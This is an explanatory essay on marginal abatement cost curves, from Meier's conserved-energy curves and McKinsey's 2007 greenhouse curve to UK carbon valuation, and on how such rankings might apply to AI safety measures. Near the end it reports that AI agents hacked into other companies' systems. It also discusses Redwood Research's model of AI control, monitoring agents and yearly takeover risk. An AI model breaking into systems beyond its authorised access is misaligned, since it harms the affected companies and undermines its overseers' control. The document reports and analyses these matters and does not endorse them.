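# Marginal Abatement Cost Curves as a Template for Ranking AI Safety Measures

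## How the 2007 McKinsey cost curve was built and what it showed

A marginal abatement cost curve is a bar chart that ranks ways of reducing some harm by their cost per unit of harm avoided. Economists and governments draw it mostly for greenhouse gases. Each bar stands for one measure, such as insulating houses, putting up wind turbines or protecting a forest. The bar's height is the measure's cost per tonne of emissions avoided, and its width is the number of tonnes the measure would avoid. The bars run from the cheapest measure on the left to the most expensive on the right. Analysts call the avoided emissions "abatement" and count them against a baseline, which is the level of emissions they expect if nobody takes any of the measures.

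The best-known marginal abatement cost curve came from the consultancy McKinsey. *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction* (Enkvist, Nauclér and Rosander, 2007) estimated that by 2030 the world could avoid 26.7 billion tonnes of emissions a year at no more than 40 euros a tonne, and that almost a quarter of this reduction would cost nothing or save money. *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (Taylor, 2012) listed McKinsey curves for a dozen countries, and by then the British government had begun to base its carbon pricing on curves of the same type.

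### Reading the curve

A hypothetical town emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and can choose from three measures. The third, carbon capture, removes carbon dioxide from a factory's exhaust and stores it underground.

| Measure | Extra cost per year | Savings per year | Tonnes avoided per year | Net cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating houses | €500,000 | €800,000 | 10,000 | −€30 |
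| Wind turbines | €1,400,000 | €1,000,000 | 20,000 | €20 |
| Carbon capture at the cement works | €750,000 | none | 15,000 | €50 |

The first block is insulation, which saves more on fuel than it costs, so it sits below the horizontal axis, 10,000 tonnes wide and 30 euros per tonne deep. Wind comes next, from 10,000 to 30,000 tonnes at a height of 20 euros per tonne, followed by carbon capture, from 30,000 to 45,000 tonnes at 50 euros per tonne. The area of each block, height times width, is the measure's annual cost to the town.

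Suppose the town council sets a target of 25,000 tonnes. It draws a vertical line at 25,000 on the horizontal axis and takes everything to the left, which is all of the insulation and three-quarters of the wind. The line meets the wind block, so the last tonne costs €20. This is the marginal cost of the target. The average cost is zero, because the €300,000 the town saves on insulation covers the €300,000 it spends on wind. If the council raises the target to 40,000 tonnes, it also needs the rest of the wind and 10,000 tonnes from the cement works. The marginal cost rises to €50, the yearly bill to €600,000 and the average cost to €15 a tonne.

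The chart can also be used to estimate how much abatement a given carbon price would produce. At a tax of 30 euros per tonne, insulation and wind would be worth doing and carbon capture would not, so emissions would fall by 30,000 tonnes. This assumes that the households and firms paying the tax face the same costs as those on the chart.

All of this assumes that the town works through the curve from left to right. If the council skips insulation because it is too much trouble to organise, meeting the 25,000-tonne target requires all the wind plus 5,000 tonnes of carbon capture, and the bill rises from nothing to €650,000.

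### From saved energy to saved carbon

The chart began in energy policy and did not originally include carbon. According to Meier's 1982 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Supply Curves of Conserved Energy*, Americans before the energy crises of the 1970s had careful statistics on coal and oil production but almost none on how much energy went into heating rooms or running refrigerators. They also estimated coal reserves without thinking of the energy people could save as a similar reserve. *Conservation Supply Curves*, an encyclopedia article by Meier and Rosenfeld, credits several people, including Amory Lovins, John Sawhill and Rosenfeld himself, with arriving at the general approach independently in the late 1970s. Meier, Rosenfeld and Janice Wright then turned it into a procedure.

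Their starting point was to treat saved energy as one more source of supply, so that a planner could set it beside a new power station and compare the two in cents per kilowatt-hour. To do so they needed a price for energy that nobody uses. They called it the cost of conserved energy:

cost of conserved energy = (I ÷ ΔE) × d ÷ (1 − (1 + d)^−n)

Here I is the investment, ΔE the energy saved each year, d the discount rate (the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere) and n the number of years the measure lasts. The part with d and n spreads the investment into equal yearly payments, as a mortgage does. In Meier and Rosenfeld's example, an efficient refrigerator costs $60 more than the standard model, uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year less and lasts ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the $60 becomes about $7.77 a year, so each saved kilowatt-hour costs a little under 2 cents. Electricity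 cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour at the time, so saving a kilowatt-hour was much cheaper than buying one.

Combining several measures into a curve takes more care, because one measure can change what the next is worth. Meier's thesis gives the example of a house that burns 150 gigajoules of fuel a year for heating and has six possible improvements. Meier first calculated the cost of each one as if it were done before all the others. Insulating the heating ducts was cheapest, at $1.60 a gigajoule, so it went first. Meier then recalculated the other five for a house with insulated ducts, chose the cheapest, and repeated the process until none were left. Insulating the walls came second and the attic third, both under $2. Tuning the furnace came last at $4.70, by which time the house needed only 59 gigajoules. With fuel at $4 a gigajoule, everything except the tune-up was worth doing. The size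 of each block on such a curve depends on which measures come before it. If the ducts can't be reached, for example, sealing the doors and windows saves 11.4 gigajoules instead of 10.3.

To estimate savings for a whole region, Meier multiplied the average saving per house by the number of houses that could take the measure, the share that installers could reach each year, and the number of years allowed. A measure's block on the curve is therefore wider over ten years than over one. The method also assumes that one average house can stand for thousands of different ones and that the errors will cancel, which Meier's thesis calls a "heroic assumption". Meier, Rosenfeld and Wright (1982), in *Supply curves of conserved energy for California's residential sector*, applied the method to the state's homes and found that they could save roughly 34 percent of their natural gas and 25 percent of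 their electricity at a cost below the going price of energy. Meier stressed that such figures describe a technical potential, with people keeping the same warmth and light as before, and do not predict what anyone will do.

Meier ends the thesis by suggesting other uses, including a "supply curve of conserved pollutants". His example is Standard Oil of Ohio, which wanted to build an oil terminal near Los Angeles and had to offset the extra hydrocarbons. The company seriously considered paying to clean up the city's dry-cleaners.

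Tim Jackson's *The Costs of Mitigating Climate Change* briefly describes how a method from energy planning came to be applied to carbon. In 1988 Jackson was working for a small environmental consultancy in London when the British government opened an inquiry into another nuclear reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Supporters argued that nuclear power was the way to deal with climate change. The campaign group Friends of the Earth doubted this and commissioned Jackson to compare the alternatives. There was no existing method for doing so, so he adapted the one energy planners used and called the result "least-cost greenhouse planning".

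*Getting out of the Greenhouse* (Jackson and Roberts, 1989) found that nuclear power was among the most expensive ways to cut Britain's carbon dioxide emissions. Outside transport, the most cost-effective measures could bring emissions 46.5 percent below their 1987 level by 2005 without any new nuclear stations. Jackson published the curve in *Energy Policy* in 1991. According to Jackson, a United Nations centre standardised the method during the 1990s, and McKinsey then popularised it.

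Carbon curves differ from the earlier energy curves in both their units and their treatment of energy prices. Taylor, whose own curves followed Jackson and Roberts, describes the conversion from energy to carbon as dividing the cost per megawatt-hour saved by the emissions per megawatt-hour saved. Meier drew the price of energy as a separate horizontal line, which a reader could move up or down without redrawing the blocks. In the carbon curves, the analyst subtracts the value of the saved energy before plotting each block. Blocks can therefore drop below zero, and the height of every block depends on a forecast of fuel prices.

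### Two kinds of curve

Curves like Jackson's are built one measure at a time, by asking engineers and other specialists what each would cost and achieve. Taylor, borrowing the terms from the energy researcher Fabian Kesicki, calls these "expert-based" and distinguishes them from "model-derived" curves, which come from a computer model of an energy system or a whole economy. Decision makers can easily confuse the two because both plot cost against tonnes. *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves*, a technical guide by Senatla, Merven and colleagues (2013), explains the difference to them.

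To get a curve out of a model, the modeller sets a carbon price, lets the simulated economy adjust, records how far emissions fall, and repeats this at higher prices, then draws a line through the points. *Marginal Abatement Costs and Marginal Welfare Costs for Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (Morris, Paltsev and Reilly, 2011) uses EPPA, a model of the world economy, and defines the curve as the relationship between tonnes abated and the carbon price. More recently, *emIAM v1.0* (Xiong, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) extracted curves from ten integrated assessment models, which combine an economy with a climate, so that other researchers could use the curves in place of the full models.

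A model-derived curve avoids counting the same tonne twice because the model links sectors, so if simulated households use less power, the simulated power stations burn less coal. But the curve doesn't show which reductions come from a particular measure, such as loft insulation. An expert-based curve lists the measures, but somebody has to reconcile the estimates by hand. A mitigation panel of the US National Academies said it had tried to make its estimates for individual technologies mutually consistent "by manual calculations". Kesicki and Ekins (2012) found in *Marginal abatement cost curves* that curves built from single measures are prone to double counting, inconsistent baselines and ignoring interactions. These curves also share some faults with model-derived ones, such as a limited treatment of uncertainty.

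The two curves also differ in how they treat measures with negative costs. The National Academies panel included them, while a survey of model results by the economist William Nordhaus, which the panel used for comparison, began its cost function at the point where people had already taken up every such measure. The curves therefore disagree about the cheapest tonnes, whatever they assume about technology.

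### The 2007 estimates

McKinsey's curve was expert-based. The team started work in the spring of 2006 with the Swedish power company Vattenfall, and five professors reviewed the results. The team took its baseline from "business as usual" projections by the International Energy Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency. These had annual emissions growing from 40 billion tonnes in 2002 to 58 billion in 2030, counting methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The team then estimated the costs and potential emissions cuts of measures in power generation, manufacturing, transport, buildings, forestry, and agriculture and waste, across six world regions. It concentrated on measures that it expected to cost 40 euros a tonne or less in 2030.

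The formula for the height of a block sits in a footnote:

abatement cost = (extra operating cost per year, including depreciation − savings per year) ÷ emissions avoided per year

The formula covers the cost of buying equipment through depreciation, which is the yearly share of the purchase price. For wind power, the extra cost is the cost of generating electricity from wind minus the cost of generating it from the cheaper fossil fuel that wind would replace. The invented town's figures are calculated the same way. Insulation costs €500,000, saves €800,000 and avoids 10,000 tonnes, which works out to −€30 a tonne.

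The same footnote adds that the formula leaves out the possible costs of a system for implementing the measures. A government that wants millions of homeowners to insulate has to write standards, send inspectors, run subsidy schemes and persuade people, and the height of the insulation block includes none of those costs. The omission probably matters least for a few large power stations and most for small jobs scattered over many households. The team also found most of its negative costs in those small jobs.

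Using those rules, Enkvist and colleagues found 26.7 gigatonnes a year of abatement available by 2030 at up to 40 euros a tonne. About 6 gigatonnes had a zero or negative cost over the life of the measure, mainly from better insulation, lighting, heating and vehicles. Economists have long argued over whether such savings are real; the McKinsey team blamed market imperfections for the failure to pursue them. Forestry was the largest sector, at 6.7 gigatonnes. Power generation and manufacturing, which had dominated the public debate, together made up less than half of the total. Developing countries accounted for more than half of the total, and about 70 percent of it needed no major technological development.

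McKinsey put nuclear power at 0 to 5 euros a tonne, the cheapest option in electricity generation. Eighteen years earlier, Jackson and Roberts had put it near the expensive end. They studied one country while McKinsey studied the world, and the two analyses came from different decades and used different cost estimates. Still, the comparison shows that the method can place the same technology at either end of the ranking, depending on the analyst's inputs.

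The team compared the supply of abatement with three targets then under discussion, each a ceiling on the long-run concentration of greenhouse gases in the air. A ceiling of 550 parts per million required about 18 gigatonnes of abatement a year by 2030, at a marginal cost of around 25 euros a tonne. A ceiling of 450 required 26 gigatonnes at 40 euros, and 400 required 33 gigatonnes at 50 euros. The article used 450 as its main case. Meeting that target would cost around 500 billion euros in 2030, or 0.6 percent of that year's projected output, if the world captured all of the low-cost abatement. If it had to use more expensive measures, the cost could reach 1,100 billion euros.

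The curve showed 26.7 gigatonnes of abatement available at up to 40 euros a tonne. The 450 target required 26, though the team put the uncertainty in the amounts needed at several gigatonnes either way. Meeting the target would therefore take nearly every measure up to 40 euros, so the ranking rules out almost none of them. The order matters only for the total cost or for a government that aims to cut less.

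The McKinsey authors wrote that readers should take the volumes as "potential abatement, not as forecasts". The figure for wind assumed that countries everywhere would have begun to act by 2008. The authors called assumptions about costs and take-up over 25 years "clearly debatable" and did not claim to be better at making them than anyone else. They did claim to have used a single method across all sectors, regions and gases, which was good enough for judging relative weights. They also assumed that the cheapest tonnes of abatement would be captured wherever in the world they were available. This would take an effective global system, which they thought might be very hard to achieve politically. They took no position on who should pay or how much abatement the world should want.

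Most of these caveats are in the body of the article. Hardly any of them are on the chart.

### The 2009 and 2010 editions

McKinsey redrew the global curve twice in the next three years. *Pathways to a Low-Carbon Economy* (2009) covered more than 200 measures in 21 regions and raised the cut-off to 60 euros. *Impact of the financial crisis on carbon economics* (Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin, 2010) updated the curve for the recession and raised the cut-off to 80 euros.

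| Edition | Baseline for 2030 | Cut-off per tonne | Abatement per year by 2030 | Share at zero or negative cost | Average cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 58 Gt | €40 | 26.7 Gt | almost a quarter | not given |
| 2009 | 70 Gt | €60 | 38 Gt | 29% | €4 |
| 2010 | 66 Gt | €80 | 38 Gt | 35% | −€6 |

The 2009 edition moved some of the warnings closer to the chart, with a note underneath describing it as the maximum potential if the world pursued every measure aggressively, and "not a forecast". The report still left the costs of running programmes off the curve because they depend on which policies a government picks, but it roughly estimated them at 1 to 5 euros a tonne, or some 40 to 200 billion euros a year for the whole curve. The blocks on the chart added up to about 150 billion, so the omitted costs could exceed the chart's total.

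McKinsey also narrowed how readers should use the curve's heights. In the 2007 article, it said the heights could be read as the price of making each measure competitive. In the 2009 report, it warned against using them to forecast carbon prices or predict when investors would switch technologies. It explained that the heights show costs to society as a whole, which exclude taxes and subsidies and assume capital at government borrowing rates, so they differ from the costs any company or household faces.

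The 2010 update is the more instructive of the two because it changed so little. The team kept its technology projections, and total abatement stayed at 38 gigatonnes, though only because the cut-off was higher; at 60 euros a tonne it would have been about 36.5. But the average cost fell by 10 euros a tonne, from a small expense to a small profit. The team attributed this to higher fuel prices. The International Energy Agency had raised its assumed oil price for 2030 from $62 to $109 a barrel, in 2006 dollars, along with its prices for gas and coal, so each unit of saved energy was worth more. In Meier's original scheme, the same change would have moved only the horizontal line marking the energy price.

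### The attraction for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Its funders face a problem like the one Jackson and Roberts described in 1989 when writing about nuclear power, efficiency and renewables. They complained that without coherent criteria the choice between options sinks into "a mire of vested interest, prejudice and preconception", and that money spent on one option is unavailable for another. An AI company can filter its model's outputs, using a second program to block instructions for making a dangerous virus, for example. It can also pay outside specialists to test a new model for hazardous abilities before release. A foundation can fund interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. These measures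 differ at least as much as insulation, wind turbines and forests do, and they compete for money and skilled people. A chart with the cost per unit of risk removed on one axis and the amount of risk removed on the other would allow them to be compared. A funder could see which measures, taken in order of cost, a given budget would cover, and a regulator could see what a stricter target would cost. The chart might even show a few measures with negative costs, such as a filter that saves its owner more in lawsuits than it costs to run.

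## Which decision a ranking is meant to serve

Anyone who ranks AI safety measures first has to say who will act on the ranking and what they control. The answer determines whose costs to count, how much effect to expect and which measures belong on the list. This step is easy to skip, but it needs no data, so people could complete it for AI today. Governments used marginal abatement cost curves to check climate targets, price carbon and plan the future of forests, and the curves suited some of those uses much better than others.

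### Carbon budgets and carbon values in Britain

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets limits, called carbon budgets, on the country's emissions over five-year periods. The Committee on Climate Change, a new advisory body, had to recommend the first three. In *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008), it considered how much Britain had to cut emissions by 2020 to stay on course for its 2050 target, what the European Union already required, and which cuts were feasible in each sector and at what cost. It recommended cutting emissions to 34 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, or 42 percent if the world reached a climate deal. The cost estimates helped to show that the country could meet these budgets, and for less than 1 percent of national income.

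The Committee recommended some measures that cost more than £40 a tonne, the carbon price it expected in 2020, because Britain would need the technologies later. It acknowledged that a government trying only to meet the 2020 target cheaply would leave these measures out, and it did not tell the government to start with the cheapest measure and work upwards. It also estimated that efficiency and lifestyle changes in homes could in theory save almost 40 million tonnes a year by 2020, more than half of it at no cost or at a profit. However, it thought 9 to 18 million tonnes was realistic for existing homes.

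A year later the government used the Committee's curves to set a single value for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials had been valuing a tonne by the damage it would do, but estimates of the damage varied too widely. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) replaced them with the cost of meeting the country's targets. For homes, transport and other sectors outside the European carbon market, the department expected emissions of 352.9 million tonnes in 2020 against a limit of 310.4 million. Officials found the gap, 42.5 million tonnes, on the curve's horizontal axis and read off the cost of the last tonne. A policy that cut emissions in these sectors for less than that cost per tonne then counted as good value.

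The department tried this with six sets of assumptions and got values from £33 to £92 a tonne. Both extremes used the government's estimates for transport. The £92 figure assumed that new cars in 2020 would emit 115 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The £33 figure assumed 95 grams, along with measures to stop people driving more as driving became cheaper. The department settled on £60, with a range of £30 to £90.

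The ranking hardly matters here. Putting two cheap measures in the wrong order would not have changed the price, which depends only on how much abatement is available below each cost. The department also warned that the measures on the curves "should not be confused with policy options". It had considered building a curve from government policies instead, but worried that this would be circular, since it wanted to use the resulting price to judge those same policies.

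Dieter Helm, an Oxford economist who reviewed the new approach for the government, wrote in *Peer Review* (2009) that it was correct if the question was which mix of policies would meet the target at least cost. The approach can't show whether the target is right, and the department kept damage estimates as one input to that decision. British officials still value carbon this way. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central figure of £273 a tonne for 2025, rising to £398 by 2050, with a range that is still plus or minus 50 percent.

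### National forest plans

Forestry was the largest sector on McKinsey's 2007 curve, and the firm later advised several rainforest countries that were preparing plans for REDD+, an international scheme that pays countries to reduce emissions from deforestation. Mongabay's *Leading model undervalues true cost of reducing deforestation, says report* (2010) covered an early attack by the Rainforest Foundation UK on this work. The foundation's director said the curve made saving forests look cheaper and easier than it was, and that governments should stop using the curve in its current form to design national plans.

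Greenpeace's *Bad Influence* followed in April 2011, with case studies of Papua New Guinea, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Indonesia and Guyana. It found no case in which McKinsey's advice would end deforestation, and argued that the plans could increase it. It also said the advice legitimised at least 10 million more hectares of logging concessions in Congo. Mongabay's *Greenpeace says McKinsey's REDD work could encourage deforestation* (2011) reported the charge that both the curve and the baselines were helping to justify industrial expansion.

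A high baseline can make an increase in deforestation count as a reduction. Suppose a country clears 100,000 hectares of forest a year and forecasts that it will soon clear 300,000. If it then clears 200,000, it can claim to have avoided 100,000 hectares of deforestation, even though it has doubled the amount it clears. A government that expects payment for each avoided hectare therefore has a reason to prefer the high forecast. The British officials had less opportunity to choose a favorable baseline, because an outside body had built their curve and the law fixed their target.

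Guyana's government rejected the Greenpeace report, according to Stabroek News' *McKinsey report could lead to hike in destructive logging* (2011). McKinsey emailed journalists a statement saying "We disagree with the report's findings and stand firmly behind our work", which the Australian news site Crikey called bland. It is hard to tell from this exchange how much extra logging, if any, the plans caused. Either way, the curve was a poor fit for the decision, because it listed ways to avoid emissions at a given cost, while these governments were deciding how much industry to allow in their forests.

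### Jaccard's warning about cheap options

The energy economist Mark Jaccard raised a different problem at an American workshop, which the National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) summarises. A curve full of cheap and profitable measures gives the impression that large cuts would cost very little. Policy makers may then conclude that they have no need for compulsory policies such as carbon prices and regulations. Jaccard thought those were the policies that really change what people buy. (The economist Ted Gayer has almost the reverse worry, that regulators use such apparent savings to justify overriding people's choices.)

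Another speaker, Jayant Sathaye of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, said that a curve accounting for all the barriers to adopting efficiency measures would show about 45 percent of the savings on the usual kind. If so, a government that relied on people to act in their own interest would get less than half the savings shown on the usual curve.

The same could happen with AI. If a chart gave output filters a negative cost, a legislator might reasonably assume that companies would install them without a law. Some would, but others might doubt the estimate, have more profitable work for their engineers, or expect someone else to pay for the harm.

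### Three users of an AI ranking

A ranking of safety measures could help an AI developer decide which safeguards to adopt, a donor decide how to divide a budget, or a government decide what to require. Outside testing of a new model before its release interests all three, and it illustrates how far their rankings could differ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a round of testing costs $2 million in fees and $1 million in staff time. It also delays the release by three weeks, which costs the developer $30 million in profit, $20 million of which goes to competitors. One unit of risk is the amount a round removes when the developer fixes what the testers find.

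The developer pays $33 million for one unit. It will compare testing with other measures its own staff can take, such as filtering outputs, monitoring the model in use or restricting access. It may also compare testing with work unrelated to safety. At the American workshop, Ed Ryder of Dow Chemical made this point about energy efficiency, which has to compete with projects like expanding production for a company's limited capital.

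The donor pays only the $2 million in fees. But it can't make a developer hand over its model or act on the results, and the developer might have paid for the testing anyway. If the grant has a one in four chance of making the difference, the donor buys a quarter of a unit on average, at $8 million per unit. Its other options are grants for research, training or advocacy. It can't add a filter to another organization's product, so even a cheap filter doesn't belong in its ranking.

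The government is considering compulsory testing for six developers. Two already test, so the rule would add four rounds of testing. Each developer loses $20 million to competitors, but the country loses none of this if the competitors are also domestic. That leaves a cost of $13 million per developer, or $52 million for the four. Inspectors cost another $8 million, which brings the total to $60 million. If one of the four pays for the tests and then ignores the findings, the country gets three units at $20 million each.

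| | Developer | Donor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $33 million | $2 million | $60 million |
| Risk removed | 1 unit | ¼ unit on average | 3 units |
| Cost per unit | $33 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| Alternatives | Filters, monitoring, restricted access | Research, training, advocacy | Reporting duties, licences, liability rules |

Testing looks cheapest to the donor, mainly because the donor's figure leaves out the $31 million that the developer would bear. A legislator who used the donor's ranking would badly underestimate the cost of a rule, and the ranking would not reflect a developer's own costs at all. Some mismatches between a ranking and its user are visible before anyone checks the numbers. The list may include measures that the user cannot adopt, or most of the cost may fall on somebody who can refuse. Another warning sign is a measure that stays near the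 top for years while hardly anyone adopts it.

The donor's decision is the closest to what the curve was designed for. Stéphane Hallegatte, a climate adviser at the World Bank, says that with a fixed budget, choosing the measures with the lowest cost per tonne gives the largest reduction. He thinks the same method works for a government that wants to cut emissions by about 10 percent but can mislead one that wants to eliminate them. For example, improving petrol engines is a cheap way to cut some emissions, but petrol cars will always emit carbon dioxide. Likewise, a government that wants to make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely might need a different list from one that wants to bring the risk close to zero.

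Governments also need different blocks. Marilyn Brown, a discussant at the American workshop, recommended "policy supply curves", in which each block is a policy, such as a building code, together with all the technologies people would adopt because of it. These curves can include the cost of running each policy. Brown's example covered nine energy-saving policies in the southern United States. In an AI version, the block would be a law requiring outside testing, with an allowance for developers that comply only on paper.

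### When developers choose by safety per unit of cost

A developer's ranking is useful only if the developer chooses safeguards for their effect on risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this is likely. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI systems that might turn against their makers, often uses a simple model in which a developer can make its AI safer by giving up some of its usefulness. There is a limit to how much the developer can or will give up. Redwood defines usefulness in several ways, including as the speed of the developer's progress. A safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all of the developer's work by 20 percent would.

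In cost-curve terms, if safeguard *i* removes an amount of risk *s<sub>i</sub>* and reduces usefulness by *c<sub>i</sub>*, the developer adopts safeguards in order of *s<sub>i</sub>* ÷ *c<sub>i</sub>*, highest first, until it reaches the total loss of usefulness it will accept. This assumes that no safeguard changes what another achieves, which Jaccard criticised in climate curves. Someone who wants more safety can either invent safeguards that remove more risk per unit of usefulness lost or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

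Redwood describes two situations in which developers would behave like this. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some total cost, and the people asking for them choose which ones. Valuable employees who threaten to quit might have this influence. They know what the safeguards cost and can see whether the company keeps its word.

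The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. The developer then looks for a way to satisfy them with the least delay, which may do little for safety. Suppose a developer will accept a delay of five days. It can spend them on monitoring its AI agents for misbehaviour, which would remove ten units of risk, or on a published audit, which would remove four. Monitoring ranks first by risk removed per day. But if the developer mainly wants to reassure legislators, who can read the audit but can't see the monitoring, it will probably choose the audit.

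Redwood's examples include employees who complain without having thought much about the risks, and outside assessors who have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. Regulators have to pick safeguards in advance, partly by what an outsider can verify, and companies lobby to change the rules. In such cases Redwood suggests ranking measures by how much effort it would take to get developers to adopt them. That effort depends partly on the cost to the developer, but also on whether the request is easy to understand, easy to verify and popular with some group. Redwood also favours safeguards that still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly.

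A legal limit on risk would avoid much of the problem. If the law capped the chance of an AI takeover that a developer could impose each year, the developer would have good reason to look for the cheapest way to stay below the cap, as Britain does with its carbon targets. Redwood considers such a law implausible. It expects developers to impose risks of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks that governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a developer did claim to be under a legal threshold, Redwood would distrust the risk assessment.

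This is reasoning about incentives, and Redwood gives no data on how often developers choose each way. It expects both to happen and thinks the cases with outside pressure may well be more important.

### The December 2026 deadlines

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the pressure on them. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and 73 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

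On 3 December, after meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the White House announced the agreement's first deadlines. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised that by 31 December it would have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor in place, and would announce how it planned to introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

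Neither account mentions comparing the costs of these measures or how much risk they would remove. The choice looks like what Redwood would expect from outside pressure, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the idea is easy to explain to a worried public. It may still be a good choice, because auditors could find problems that a company's own staff have missed or kept quiet about, and a ranking might have put auditing first.

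The companies have not yet decided what their minimum standards will contain. Developers make this decision, so a ranking meant to help with it should count lost speed and sales as costs and list only controls that the company can put in place itself.

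## Choosing a unit of risk reduction and a baseline

The horizontal axis of a cost curve needs a unit and a baseline. Climate analysts could take both from scientists and official forecasters. Anyone ranking AI safety measures has to choose their own, and the choice can change which measures rank first.

### How the tonne works

Climate curves measure abatement in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. An engineer can measure emissions directly, or at least calculate them from the fuel a boiler burns. Tonnes also add up, so cutting 10,000 with insulation and 20,000 with wind turbines cuts 30,000 in total. Because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, a tonne does about the same damage whether it comes from a car in Ohio or a cement works in India.

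Converting other gases to carbon dioxide equivalent requires choosing a time period. Some measures cut methane, for example, which warms the air much more strongly than carbon dioxide but mostly breaks down within a couple of decades. To put both gases on one axis, analysts compare the warming each causes over a set number of years. They usually choose 100 years, though for methane they sometimes choose 20, as the German research institute Öko-Institut notes. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and roughly 80 over 20. Suppose the invented town can capture methane from its landfill for €900 a tonne. Measured over 100 years, the capture costs €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and ranks after wind power, which costs €20. Measured over 20 years, it costs about €11 and ranks ahead of wind power.

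Physics alone doesn't determine how many years to use when converting other gases to tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), the UN's panel of climate scientists put forward 20, 100 and 500 years in 1990 for discussion only, and governments later picked 100 for the Kyoto Protocol. The panel revises the conversion factors in every assessment, and their uncertainty is around 40 percent. The tonne still works as a unit, partly because nearly everyone uses the same convention and partly because most emissions are carbon dioxide, which needs no conversion.

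### Percentage points and microdooms

AI developers do not supply a ready-made unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's safety policy 0 percent on quantifying its risk tolerance, because the policy referred only to "severe harm" and did not define it.

One option is to measure reductions in the probability of a catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an online forum post, measures risk in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. The unit measures absolute reductions, so as long as everyone has the same catastrophe in mind, going from 20 to 10 percent counts the same as going from 70 to 60, although only the first halves the risk. One commenter adds that people who disagree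 wildly about how many humans will ever live can still use the unit to compare today's projects.

But nobody can measure a microdoom. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the risk could still have been 1 percent or 20 percent. The post's estimates of the average impact of a career in AI safety range from 10 to 286 microdooms, and each starts from an assumed total risk reduction for a whole workforce.

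Another commenter points out that the number of microdooms averted also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose AI poses a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in each decade, and a measure cuts this decade's risk to 9 percent. If the danger then ends, the measure averts 10,000 microdooms. If the danger lasts ten decades, the measure averts only about 3,900, because there is a good chance of a catastrophe later anyway. Analysts can avoid this problem by measuring the reduction in percentage points over a stated period, such as the next ten years.

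To decide how much to spend, a funder also has to put a price on the unit. The post equates one microdoom with about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. At $5,000 each, roughly what the best global health charities need to save a life, that comes to $40 million. The economist Charles Jones starts instead from the $10 million that the US government generally uses for a life when it sets safety rules, according to an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). Applied to the whole world, that figure makes a microdoom worth $80 billion, or 2,000 times as much.

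The $5,000 price suits a donor, who could save a life some other way for that amount. The $10 million price suits a government better, because it reflects what people will pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on giving great weight to future generations. Neither price changes the order of the measures, because it multiplies every block by the same number. Percentage points could therefore help a donor divide money between research on different catastrophes, if they are willing to rely on judgement for the numbers.

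### Expected deaths and dollars

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) favours expected annual damage, which people can compare across AI risks and with better-studied dangers in other industries. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each route an attacker might take:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attempt. The calculation subtracts the harm that attackers would do without AI and adds up the results across routes.

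*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) combines victim surveys with security spending figures to estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI raised cybercrime by 2 percent, it would add $10 billion a year, but Lukosiute and colleagues say the data are too incomplete to reveal such small increases directly. An analyst who ranks a safeguard by dollars saved may therefore be unable to observe the savings.

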